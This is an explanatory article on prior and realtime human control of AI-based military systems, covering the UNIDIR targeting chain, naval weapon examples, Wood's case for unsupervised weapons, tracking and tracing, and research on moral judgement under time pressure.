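# Prior and realtime human control of AI-based military systems: time to deliberate against knowledge of the situation

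## What prior control and realtime control are

Prior control and realtime control are two ways for people to govern AI-based military systems, which range from armed drones to software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile. Under prior control, people act before a moral problem arises, by choosing the system's targets, limiting where and when it may operate, or writing rules it has to follow. Under realtime control, they act during the problem or immediately before it, by approving or vetoing a step or by steering the machine themselves. Timing matters because it affects both how long people can think about a decision and how much they know when they make it.

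The terms "prior control" and "realtime control" come from the Dutch research organisation TNO. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch, Neerincx and Steen, 2023) sets them out as part of a method for designing teams of soldiers and machines. The practice is much older than the terms, as an ordinary strike mission shows.

### One mission, many decisions

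Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a scenario in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

People make decisions about this mission long before the launch and perhaps after it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, drew up a chain of such decisions for UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. It has 24 stages, from the political choice to intervene down to the attack and its assessment. The full list is also in UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition. Applied to the tanks, the chain looks like this:

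| Level | Stages | What people decide | In the tank mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 2 | Whether to use force; political aims and any mandate | A government goes to war and states its aims |
| Strategic | 4 | Campaign objectives; a threshold for civilian casualties; permitted and forbidden groups of targets; rules of engagement | Enemy armour goes on the list of permitted targets |
| Operational | 7 | Objectives at this level; analysis, validation, nomination and ranking of targets; choice of weapon and estimate of collateral damage; approval, with or without limits | A commander approves the formation as a target and limits the attack |
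| Tactical planning | 5 | Details of the target; weapon effects; contingencies; preparation of equipment; briefing | Planners fix the search area and what the drones do if communications fail |
| Tactical execution | 6 | Find, locate and identify, track, weigh the attack, engage or call off, assess | An operator releases the swarm and, while a link holds, can confirm the tanks or cancel; afterwards someone decides whether to strike again |

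Eighteen of the 24 stages take place before any person or machine starts to look for the tanks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the chain to an iceberg because most of the decisions that shape the visible attack are out of sight. The number of stages is a poor measure of their importance, since one order to cancel at the last moment undoes everything before it. The chain is also a simplification. Its vocabulary draws on Western doctrine, and it leaves out self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces.

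Three terms recur along the chain. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from non-combatants. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rules of engagement are standing orders on when, how and how far a force may use violence, and they may be stricter than the law but not looser. The casualty threshold at the strategic level is the number of civilian casualties above which a commander needs permission from higher up. It is separate from proportionality, so an attack that stays below it can still be disproportionate.

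The chain of command doesn't depend on AI, as armed forces have long spread command over many people and long periods. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe how each order uses new information to make an earlier order more precise or to change its direction. "Enemy armour" at the strategic level becomes "this formation" when the commander approves it, then "these vehicles, inside this search area" in the mission plan, and possibly "leave that one" when the drones are overhead. No single person makes the moral decision in such a chain, so it can be hard to hold one person responsible afterwards, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

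Militaries also distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to analyse the information rigorously, from dynamic targeting, in which they go through largely the same steps quickly because the target appeared too late for the full process. The tanks are a dynamic target, so the commander has to do in minutes much of the thinking that could have been spread over days, though it still happens before launch.

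### Moral decisions and meaningful human control

Both kinds of control are about moral decisions, which van Diggelen and colleagues define as decisions that affect human values. In war the most obvious of these values is physical integrity, but privacy, safety and equality also count. The values may belong to the decision-maker or to other people, and the decision may affect them directly or indirectly. Decisions to refrain from acting and decisions to delegate are also moral decisions. The brigade commander who lets the swarm choose individual tanks has therefore made a moral decision, as has a person who flies an unarmed camera drone low over people's homes.

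Meaningful human control is the requirement that people make the moral decisions. The phrase came out of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. Van Diggelen and colleagues use a version in which people must be able to make all the moral decisions and machines must make none. To be able to decide, people need enough time, information and situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to follow. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew aimed it at.

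*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier definition of human control from a NATO research group: people must be able to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system, so that they can bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. The paper derives two conditions from this definition. The person must understand the situation and the system well enough to predict what the system will do, and must have enough time to make the choice. On the paper's reading, the definition covers everything from responses within seconds to decisions that take effect hours or months later, such as those made in mission preparation or system design, so it includes both realtime and prior control without using either term.

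Exactly what meaningful human control means is still disputed, and van der Waa and colleagues say it has no commonly accepted definition. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve experts from the military, engineering, philosophy and human factors for *Capturing the Design Space of Meaningful Human Control in Military Systems*, and found that they agreed on some points and differed on others. US policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

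Van der Waa and colleagues hold that people need not be involved all the time. A system can be under meaningful human control even if machines produce every action during an operation, provided that people experience control (for example because they gave the instructions beforehand) and that the system's behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines. On that view, prior control can be enough by itself. Governments have tended to start from realtime control instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that most governments agree control has to mean more than being able to abort an attack at the final moment. If those governments are right, a last-second veto is not enough, however well the operator can see the target.

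### What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon use a different distinction. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets Pentagon policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that this definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may change.

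The definition is about what happens after activation. It leaves open how tightly people constrained the weapon beforehand, so an autonomous weapon can be under a great deal of prior control. It can also be under realtime control. The Pentagon's category, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced in full, includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which can fire without any action from that person. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but the operator may have selected them some time earlier. The drone swarm would arguably pass as semi-autonomous at launch, because a person picked out that particular formation, even though nobody has to intervene after that.

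In international talks in September 2026, 128 states agreed on a similar description, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). It covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with force and without human intervention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by the former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, calls this a characterisation that falls short of a definition. Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

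On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the gas station, and software on board then appears to have picked the specific target, probably propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the wreckage held a small Nvidia computer and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Much of this rests on how Ukrainian commanders and investigators interpreted the recovered parts. If they are right, the operators exercised prior control by sending the drone to the gas station but had no realtime control over its choice of the specific target.

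### Why armed forces want machines that act unsteered

Until fairly recently, most military robots did only what an operator told them to do. The armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were remote-controlled, and a person made each decision to release a weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want more autonomous systems.

A robot can lose its radio link when it is indoors or in a tunnel, or when the enemy jams the signal. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was planned around this problem. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could adjust its flight path and pick out targets with its own cameras after it lost the signal. A June 2026 report, based on the word of a Ukrainian drone developer, describes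 ten Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing their communications link.

Speed is another reason. Cyber operations run at machine speed, and a hypersonic missile leaves no time for a person to aim the defence by hand. This pressure predates modern AI by decades. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne close-in guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The pressure for speed has since spread to planning attacks. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran in early 2026, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Much of the AI involved was decision support, which recommends targets to people and is not itself a weapon.

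A force with hundreds of drones also cannot give each one a pilot. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that the United States needed "both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But an operator can sometimes oversee several drones and still make each decision to fire. The US company Anduril sells its Altius drones as teams under a single operator, and according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, that operator makes the final call on each engagement.

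All these pressures mainly affect realtime control. Jamming can end it, a very fast threat can leave the operator too little time to respond even when the link works, and a large swarm divides one person's attention among many machines. People can still write rules and set limits before launch, though they may have to do it in a hurry, as with the tanks. An enemy can't jam a rule that is already on board, so prior control is sometimes the only control available, which is part of the case for it.

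### The trade-off

Van Diggelen and colleagues claim that when people can choose between prior and realtime control, they trade time to deliberate against knowledge of the situation. Lead time is the interval between a human decision and the action that carries it out. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes something similar when it warns that autonomy puts distance in time between decisions to use force and their consequences. A long lead time gives people more deliberation time, which is time to think through a moral decision before it takes effect. But the further the decision is from the actual dilemma, the less accurate their context information becomes, meaning the facts of the particular situation, such as whether civilians are present. With a short lead time, those facts are available if they reach the person deciding, but there may be too little time to weigh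 them. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that a good design will typically have people make moral decisions as early as possible and keep realtime control for last-minute adjustments. They base this on reasoning about how command works, and give no figures for how quickly knowledge of a situation becomes outdated or how much better people decide when they have longer to think.

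## When a machine carries out a human decision and when it makes its own

The advice to make moral decisions early is sound only if those decisions still determine what the machine does later. A commander who decides on Monday what a weapon may attack on Tuesday controls the attack only if the weapon follows that decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues would let machines carry out moral decisions but not make them. They admit that the line between the two is hard to draw, and they use three naval weapons to show why.

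### A torpedo, a mine and an armed vessel

A guided torpedo clearly carries out a human decision, because the crew has already chosen the ship and the torpedo only has to reach it. Van Diggelen and colleagues class guided torpedoes as AI that follows instructions people programmed in advance and typically behaves deterministically, giving the same output for the same input. The crew can therefore know what the guidance will do, but not whether the ship will still be a proper target when the torpedo arrives.

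People program an intelligent naval mine to explode when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, the characteristic sound the ship makes. Whoever lays the mine chooses the sound and the place. The software determines whether a passing sound matches, and so which ship the mine destroys and when. A different ship that sounded similar enough would also set off the mine.

At the far end, people program an unmanned surface vessel to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. They have specified little more than a purpose, and the software determines which contacts are threats. No sensor measures "threat" the way a microphone measures sound. Whether a fast boat on a converging course is a threat depends on who is aboard, what they intend and what else is happening nearby, and two experienced officers might well disagree.

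The target descriptions in this series get broader and, separately, take more judgement to apply. An order to sink everything longer than 20 metres would be extremely broad, but a machine could apply it by measuring length. The person who gave the order would have made a terrible moral decision, and the machine would only carry it out. "Threat" is harder because the order does not define it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that the three weapons lie on a spectrum, and that experts have to judge whether a given machine has some freedom in interpreting its commands. Elsewhere in the chapter they use a stricter test, which excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would disqualify even the torpedo, since its steering affects whether it hits. Freedom of interpretation is the better test, and it fits what they say about the torpedo.

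The surroundings can remove much of that freedom. Goalkeeper, an anti-missile system for ships from the defence company Thales, can fire autonomously, but navies use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. There, "threat" means little more than a fast object flying at the ship. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) also treats Goalkeeper as a system for which a fairly simple set of rules may be enough. An armed vessel ordered to attack threats among fishing boats would need far more than simple rules.

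### Training examples

With machine learning, people may never write a target description. A designer chooses examples, and the software derives a pattern from them. Van Diggelen and colleagues count choosing the examples as a form of prior control. This choice influences the machine, but it is less clear that the designer has decided what the machine will do.

A well-known example from image recognition shows the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, then sorted new pictures without a mistake. It turned out to be responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

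The people who picked those photographs wanted to separate wolves from huskies, but the machine learned to separate snow from grass, and its good results hid the difference. The same could happen with the naval mine if all the recordings of enemy ships used to train it came from one stretch of water. The mine might then respond to some feature of that water, which nobody had chosen as a target.

Testing can close much of this gap. If designers vary the background and the classifier still picks out the right ships, they can say with good reason what they have fixed in advance. Without such tests, choosing training examples is prior control only in a weak sense.

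### A machine with a model of human values

Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss a still harder case, "artificial moral agents", which use a computational model of morality to work out the morally right action for themselves. A surveillance drone of this kind would work out for itself how low it may fly over people, without a human briefing it first.

This should not meet their own definition, because the machine makes a moral decision. Yet they suggest that one might say people control the decisions indirectly if every value in the model comes from people. They add that this might be the only feasible form of prior control for very capable machines in complex settings. They also note that others consider such machines incompatible with meaningful human control, and that the technology was at an early stage when they wrote.

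Elands and colleagues, also at TNO, propose a similar approach called "human-before-the-loop". Before the mission, people express their values in a mathematical "harm model". The model is for use when realtime control is unrealistic, for example during a saturation attack, in which an attacker sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle.

They illustrate it with a story about a United Nations compound. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades are approaching, and so are refugees on foot. The commander watches through a camera drone so that she doesn't shoot down drones above the refugees. Then she loses the picture. She can keep firing and risk killing refugees, cease fire and let the drones attack, or switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. The system still receives data from the camera drone, and its designers built it not to shoot at drones flying above people,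 though it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She switches it to automatic.

In the story the system has an advanced model of moral, ethical and legal considerations, but it mostly relies on one definite rule, which is not to fire at a drone that is above people. This makes the system more like the mine than the armed vessel. The merits or faults of a value model would become apparent only when every option harms somebody and no rule covers the case.

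Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains why such cases are difficult even with a perfect list of human values. Often the reasons for two options make neither one better, yet the options aren't equally good. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. A machine could get around this by giving every reason a numerical score, but Kozlovski points out that this would imply a common measure, which the reasons often lack.

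In the compound example, therefore, a harm model with numerical weights would always produce an answer about soldiers and refugees. It would do so even when the people who set the weights would have found no answer themselves, so they would have chosen the weights without deciding how to resolve the dilemma.

Elands and colleagues accept that world models and moral models only approximate reality. They say the human operator must take over if the model doesn't cover the situation. But taking over is realtime control, and they propose harm models for exactly the situations where realtime control may be impossible.

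### Why the "loop" is a different distinction

Much of the debate on autonomous weapons uses different terms. Wood (2026) gives the usual definitions in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. A human has a direct role in the decision-making of an in-the-loop system. An on-the-loop system carries out attacks without human input, but a human can override it at any time. Nobody can guide or override an off-the-loop system once it is deployed.

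These terms describe what the human does while the machine operates, not what people decided beforehand. The torpedo, the mine and the armed vessel are all off the loop if nobody can reach them after launch, even though people decided far more about the torpedo's target than about the vessel's.

A fictional case shows how focusing on the loop can distract from this. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks an operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six non-combatants. Public discussion then turns to whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco argues that this is the wrong question, because a campaign planner had earlier authorised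 the drone to strike in remote areas. The operator appeared to be in the loop, but the strike went ahead because an earlier arrangement allowed the drone to fire without an answer.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) comes closer to the distinction between prior and realtime control. It separates human control by design from a "finger on the button" that lets a person stop an engagement as a last resort. Both categories are narrower than the TNO terms. Realtime control includes approving and steering as well as emergency stops, and prior control includes orders that a commander gives long after the system has been designed.

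For the same reason, prior and realtime control are not the same as control at design time and at use time. Elands and colleagues divide a system's life into governance, design, configuration and operation, and Trabucco uses a similar sequence of design, operational planning and engagement. Those are stages in the life of the machine, whereas prior and realtime control depend on when a moral problem arises. An officer who names the targets an hour before launch is already using the machine, but exercises prior control. Even an operator in the loop exercises prior control when steering a patrolling drone away from a village long before it gets there.

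Van Diggelen and colleagues aren't quite consistent about where prior control ends. They first define realtime control as control "at the same time the moral problem arises", with remote steering as the example. Their summary a few paragraphs later adds decisions made "shortly before" the problem, without saying how shortly. They treat the torpedo's launch as a decision made in advance, but if the torpedo runs for only a minute or two, the launch might also count as realtime control under the wider definition. That definition suits practice better, because someone who approves a strike usually does so before the weapon arrives, but it makes the boundary between prior and realtime control a matter of degree.

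### Wood's argument for weapons that nobody supervises

Wood, whose article appeared online in November 2025, defends prior control in its purest form. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that is entirely out of their reach once they have launched it. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Machines don't decide anything. They take in data and run processes that people set up, and this remains true when some of the processes are probabilistic.
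2. Nobody fully controls outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians might be inside, but we still say that the soldier controls the grenade.
3. Control doesn't have to take place at the moment of the attack. Otherwise anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery would all be inherently suspect, and Wood thinks they clearly aren't.
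4. People can narrow in advance what an unsupervised weapon might do. They can choose its hardware (a drone with one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building), when and where it operates, which sensors have to agree before it fires, how confident the classification has to be, and which markings it must never attack.
5. If people understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects reasonably well and to set suitable limits, then what it does follows from their choices.

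Wood concludes that such a weapon is "will-extending", meaning that it carries the user's intention further than the user could alone, and that it is therefore under meaningful human control. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes drawing up advance control directives before deployment, which might be one way to set the rules.

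Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Deployers who know this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it still destroys a bulldozer, he considers it under control because the deployers knew of the risk and accepted it.

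He limits the argument by assuming that states and soldiers act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field. A weapon that changed its own targeting after launch would undermine the fifth premise, since nobody could foresee what it would do.

Wood contrasts these weapons with "will-offloading" systems, through which people hand their judgement over to a machine. His leading example is decision support software that recommends targets to an analyst. He argues that people have to think through an engagement before an autonomous weapon carries it out, whereas decision support software gives its recommendation first, which influences everything the analyst thinks afterwards. Analysts who simply defer to the software have no meaningful control, even though they approve every strike. The user of an autonomous weapon can therefore have more control than these analysts, even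 without approving individual strikes.

The contrast is useful, but it seems to depend on how people use a system rather than on the type of system. Wood partly concedes this when he says that design and training affect whether decision support improves an analyst's judgement or replaces it. The same should hold for weapons. A commander who launches the armed vessel because the manufacturer vouches for its threat classifier, without asking what the classifier treats as a threat, has also offloaded the judgement.

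### When the target description is broad

Critics of autonomous weapons object that prior control of this kind leaves the real moral judgement to the machine. Human Rights Watch, as Wood quotes it, wants human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Peter Asaro and others, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The reasoning is that a general instruction doesn't settle particular cases, because someone who orders a vessel to attack threats has not yet considered the boat that will appear tomorrow.

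Wood replies that a requirement to control each attack would amount to a ban. It would rule out anti-missile defences that militaries have used for decades and most people find unobjectionable. It might also rule out weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, if each impact counts as a separate attack. He adds that in the law of war, an "attack" can be a larger operation than a single strike.

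This is a good answer to the demand for a near-time decision, but a weaker one to the worry about broad descriptions. Even if machines only run processes (the first premise), whether the people in the boat live still depends on a classification that no person made. The argument therefore depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which succeed only as far as people have narrowed the possibilities. Wood can name the likely mistake of the anti-tank weapon, but a commander who sends out the armed vessel may be unable to say what its mistakes would look like.

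Wood and his critics also mean different things by control. Wood asks whether people control the weapon, while his critics ask whether people made the moral decision about each target. A commander might control the vessel without making those decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues define meaningful human control in terms of moral decisions, so under their definition it isn't enough for Wood to show that the weapon reflects its user's general intention.

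### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more exact standard, which doesn't require a human decision close to the attack. They start from a philosophical theory in which a person is morally responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and belongs to that person. They adapt this theory into two necessary conditions for people and machines working together.

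Tracking requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, if children were at the target, the system should register them, and if there were none, it shouldn't report any. Its behaviour should then change in line with the reasons of the people responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature and not with the humidity. The wolf classifier doesn't meet the tracking requirement because it responds to the snow instead of the animal.

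Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. For example, the programmers may know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires.

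Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. He gives the example of his office thermostat, which holds the room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. It is still under his control, and if he forgets to change it, the failure is his. He adds that international law does not require a weapon to respond to moral reasons.

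Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by not requiring the machine to respond to every good reason. On their account, an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions if a commander knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon and it does what the commander wants. The thermostat could satisfy them in the same way, because it follows Wood's reason for setting it. This brings the two accounts closer together but makes tracking less definite, because whether a machine meets that condition depends on whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about that.

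None of these authors judges all three naval weapons. The table applies their criteria to each one, on the assumption that nobody can intervene after launch.

| | Guided torpedo | Acoustic mine | Vessel that attacks threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fixed | A particular ship | A sound and a place | A purpose |
| What they left to the machine | Reaching the ship | Whether a passing sound matches | What counts as a threat |
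| Wood | Under control if the crew understand the weapon | Under control if those who lay it know what else might match | Under control only if limits make its attacks foreseeable |
| Critics who require a near-time decision | Passes, if the launch comes close enough to the attack | Fails | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Can meet both conditions | Tracking depends on how well the sound stands for an enemy ship | Tracking probably fails in busy waters; tracing fails if commanders overestimate it |

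Whether the mine meets the tracking condition is less clear than it may look, because the mine uses a sound as a proxy for "enemy warship", much as snow was a proxy for "wolf". If the enemy crew surrendered, their ship would sound the same, but the reason for sinking it would be gone. A mine could still meet the condition if the people who laid it had good grounds to think that no enemy crew would surrender while it was active.

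In the case of the vessel, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sided with the critics about the machines of 2018. They held that a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, because it couldn't respond to distinctions such as the one between ordinary civilians and those who seem to have joined the fighting. They left open the possibility that later weapons could be under such control if people restricted them to the right kind of operation.

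Wood's verdict depends on which part of his article one applies. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. By that standard, any commander who launches the vessel controls it. But he also says that deploying a weapon isn't enough for control and that "competence is key", which means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. By this second standard, a commander who can't say what the vessel will treat as a threat lacks meaningful control of it on Wood's account too.

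## Deliberation time and the argument for deciding in advance

The main argument for prior control is that moral decisions need time for reflection and the moment of action often allows very little, so people should decide earlier. A commander, for example, needs time to study what a weapon will treat as a threat and then to decide whether its likely mistakes are acceptable.

Experiments on hurried moral judgement support the first step of the argument less than one might expect, and the conclusion is stronger than the steps justify, though each step sounds like common sense.

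### What there is to think about

Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and target the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option puts different people at risk, and the principles of distinction and proportionality do little to settle which is right.

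With an hour to spare, the soldiers could look for a fourth option, try to find out who lives there, or consider how they would judge the air strike if they learned it had killed a family. Under fire, they will probably choose from whatever comes to mind. Training can help somewhat. Kate Devitt, the philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote *Meaningful human command*, accepts that soldiers can practise quick moral responses, such as giving first aid to wounded comrades even when it delays the mission. She doesn't think conscious, reflective reasoning can be sped up in the same way.

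### Moral judgement against the clock

Psychologists have mostly studied hurried moral judgement with sacrificial dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In a harsher version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people's quick response is to reject such sacrifices, and they accept them when slower reasoning overrides that intuition. If he is right, people in a hurry should accept fewer sacrifices.

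Some small experiments found this pattern. Suter and Hertwig, for example, found it with 67 participants, though only in dilemmas where a person has to do the harm directly. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* raises the alternative explanation that hurried people may simply say "no" to a hard question, which in these dilemmas is also the answer that avoids harming anyone directly.

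*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test, in which 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged the same four dilemmas. About half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of judgements and the delayed group in 45.3%, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.10). The footbridge dilemma showed a clear effect in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction, with 25% of the hurried group thinking it right to push the stranger, against 15% of the delayed group. In a second experiment, 311 students in Sweden judged the dilemmas, some of them after a tiring attention task or while holding long numbers in memory. Again there was no significant overall difference.

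In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) also found the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. They gave the standard trolley problem to 119 female students in Japan. The share of answers in favour of the sacrifice was 52.9% when the students answered intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion.

Rehren (2024) pooled this literature in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, distracting tasks, fatigue or stress, and instructions to think more or less carefully. The pooled effect was in the direction Greene predicted but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). On a question that splits people evenly, that would shift the result by two or three percentage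 points. Small studies with contrary results seemed to be missing from the published record. When Rehren corrected for this with a standard method, the estimate fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

The results varied a great deal, so the average may hide real effects in particular conditions. Among studies that checked that their manipulation worked, the pooled effect was 0.11, just large enough to be statistically significant. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes earlier experiments in which people under acute stress leaned more towards rules against doing harm. Still, most of the evidence is against the claim that time pressure reliably pushes moral judgement in one direction.

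Soldiers may still need time to think, despite these results. Sacrificial dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can measure which kind of judgement people make but not whether it is a good one. When different people answer under each condition, as in the experiments by Tinghög and colleagues, similar percentages could hide many changes of mind that cancel out. The dilemmas also supply all the facts and both options, whereas the soldiers outside the apartment building would need much of their time to establish the facts and identify their options.

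They also make it obvious that there is a moral question. On operations, somebody first has to notice the question. According to research cited in *Battlefield ethics training*, people who have lost sleep are worse at recognising moral issues.

Most participants in Rehren's studies were students or people recruited online, and soldiers may judge differently. Thompson, Granek and Vartanian (2026) describe such a difference in *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, a review of research at a Canadian defence laboratory. The researchers turned a real commander's dilemma into a scenario in which civilians fleeing shelling ask to enter a military camp. Civilian respondents were about evenly divided on whether to let them in, while about 80% of military respondents refused. The military respondents tended to justify refusal by its longer-term consequences for the deployment,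 and only partly by the rules.

To check that their time limits worked, Tinghög and colleagues also gave people a question with a right answer, and the results are more relevant to targeting than those from the trolley problems. People could win money by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One held 100 jellybeans, 9% of them coloured, and the other held 10, of which 10% were coloured. The smaller bowl gave the better chance, but 33.8% of people with a seven-second limit chose the larger one, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. Hurry made people worse at weighing probabilities, even though it did not consistently change their moral judgements. The case for deliberation time is therefore stronger if it is based on avoiding mistakes and finding options than if it is based on the idea that hurried people have worse values.

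### Thinking early and deciding early

Whether people have time to deliberate at the moment of action depends on the mission. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds. The operator of an unarmed aircraft that is following a suspicious vehicle can sometimes keep following it, since nobody on board is in danger, but the vehicle may get away or reach its target. On long undersea surveillance missions, people have plenty of time, but Devitt expects their attention to wane because so little happens.

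When there is no time to deliberate in the moment, people should think about the problem earlier, but they may still be able to leave the decision until then. A platoon can spend an afternoon in training arguing about the apartment-building problem and still leave the choice to whoever is there on the day. Devitt cites research in which people who had trained without time pressure to handle uncertain information could decide faster when time was short. This kind of preparation gives people time to deliberate without a long lead time, so the decision can still use current information about the context.

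Preparation alone can't control a machine that has lost contact with its operator. It also leaves each person to apply their own priorities in the field, and some people think individuals should not decide those priorities at all.

### Santoro and the white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes this view in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. His example is a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and little else is known. Any particular white van may be harmless or may be carrying fighters or explosives, and people have to judge by weak cues such as its movements, the time of day, known threats nearby and whether its behaviour fits local habits.

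Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person on the spot can read such cues. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person's judgement, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. He gives a similar reply to the objection that combat is too varied for any model. If a situation is so new that a model trained on extensive data fails, he sees little reason to expect one tired operator to do better.

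He then considers two possible errors, missing a real threat and attacking a harmless van. With the same information, making one error rarer makes the other more common. For Santoro, how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer wrongful attacks is a matter of doctrine, law and political accountability. He argues that people should decide this when they design the system, because operators under pressure would decide it inconsistently. Operators would then monitor the system for signs of general failure, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, and step in if they found any, but they wouldn't second-guess its individual decisions.

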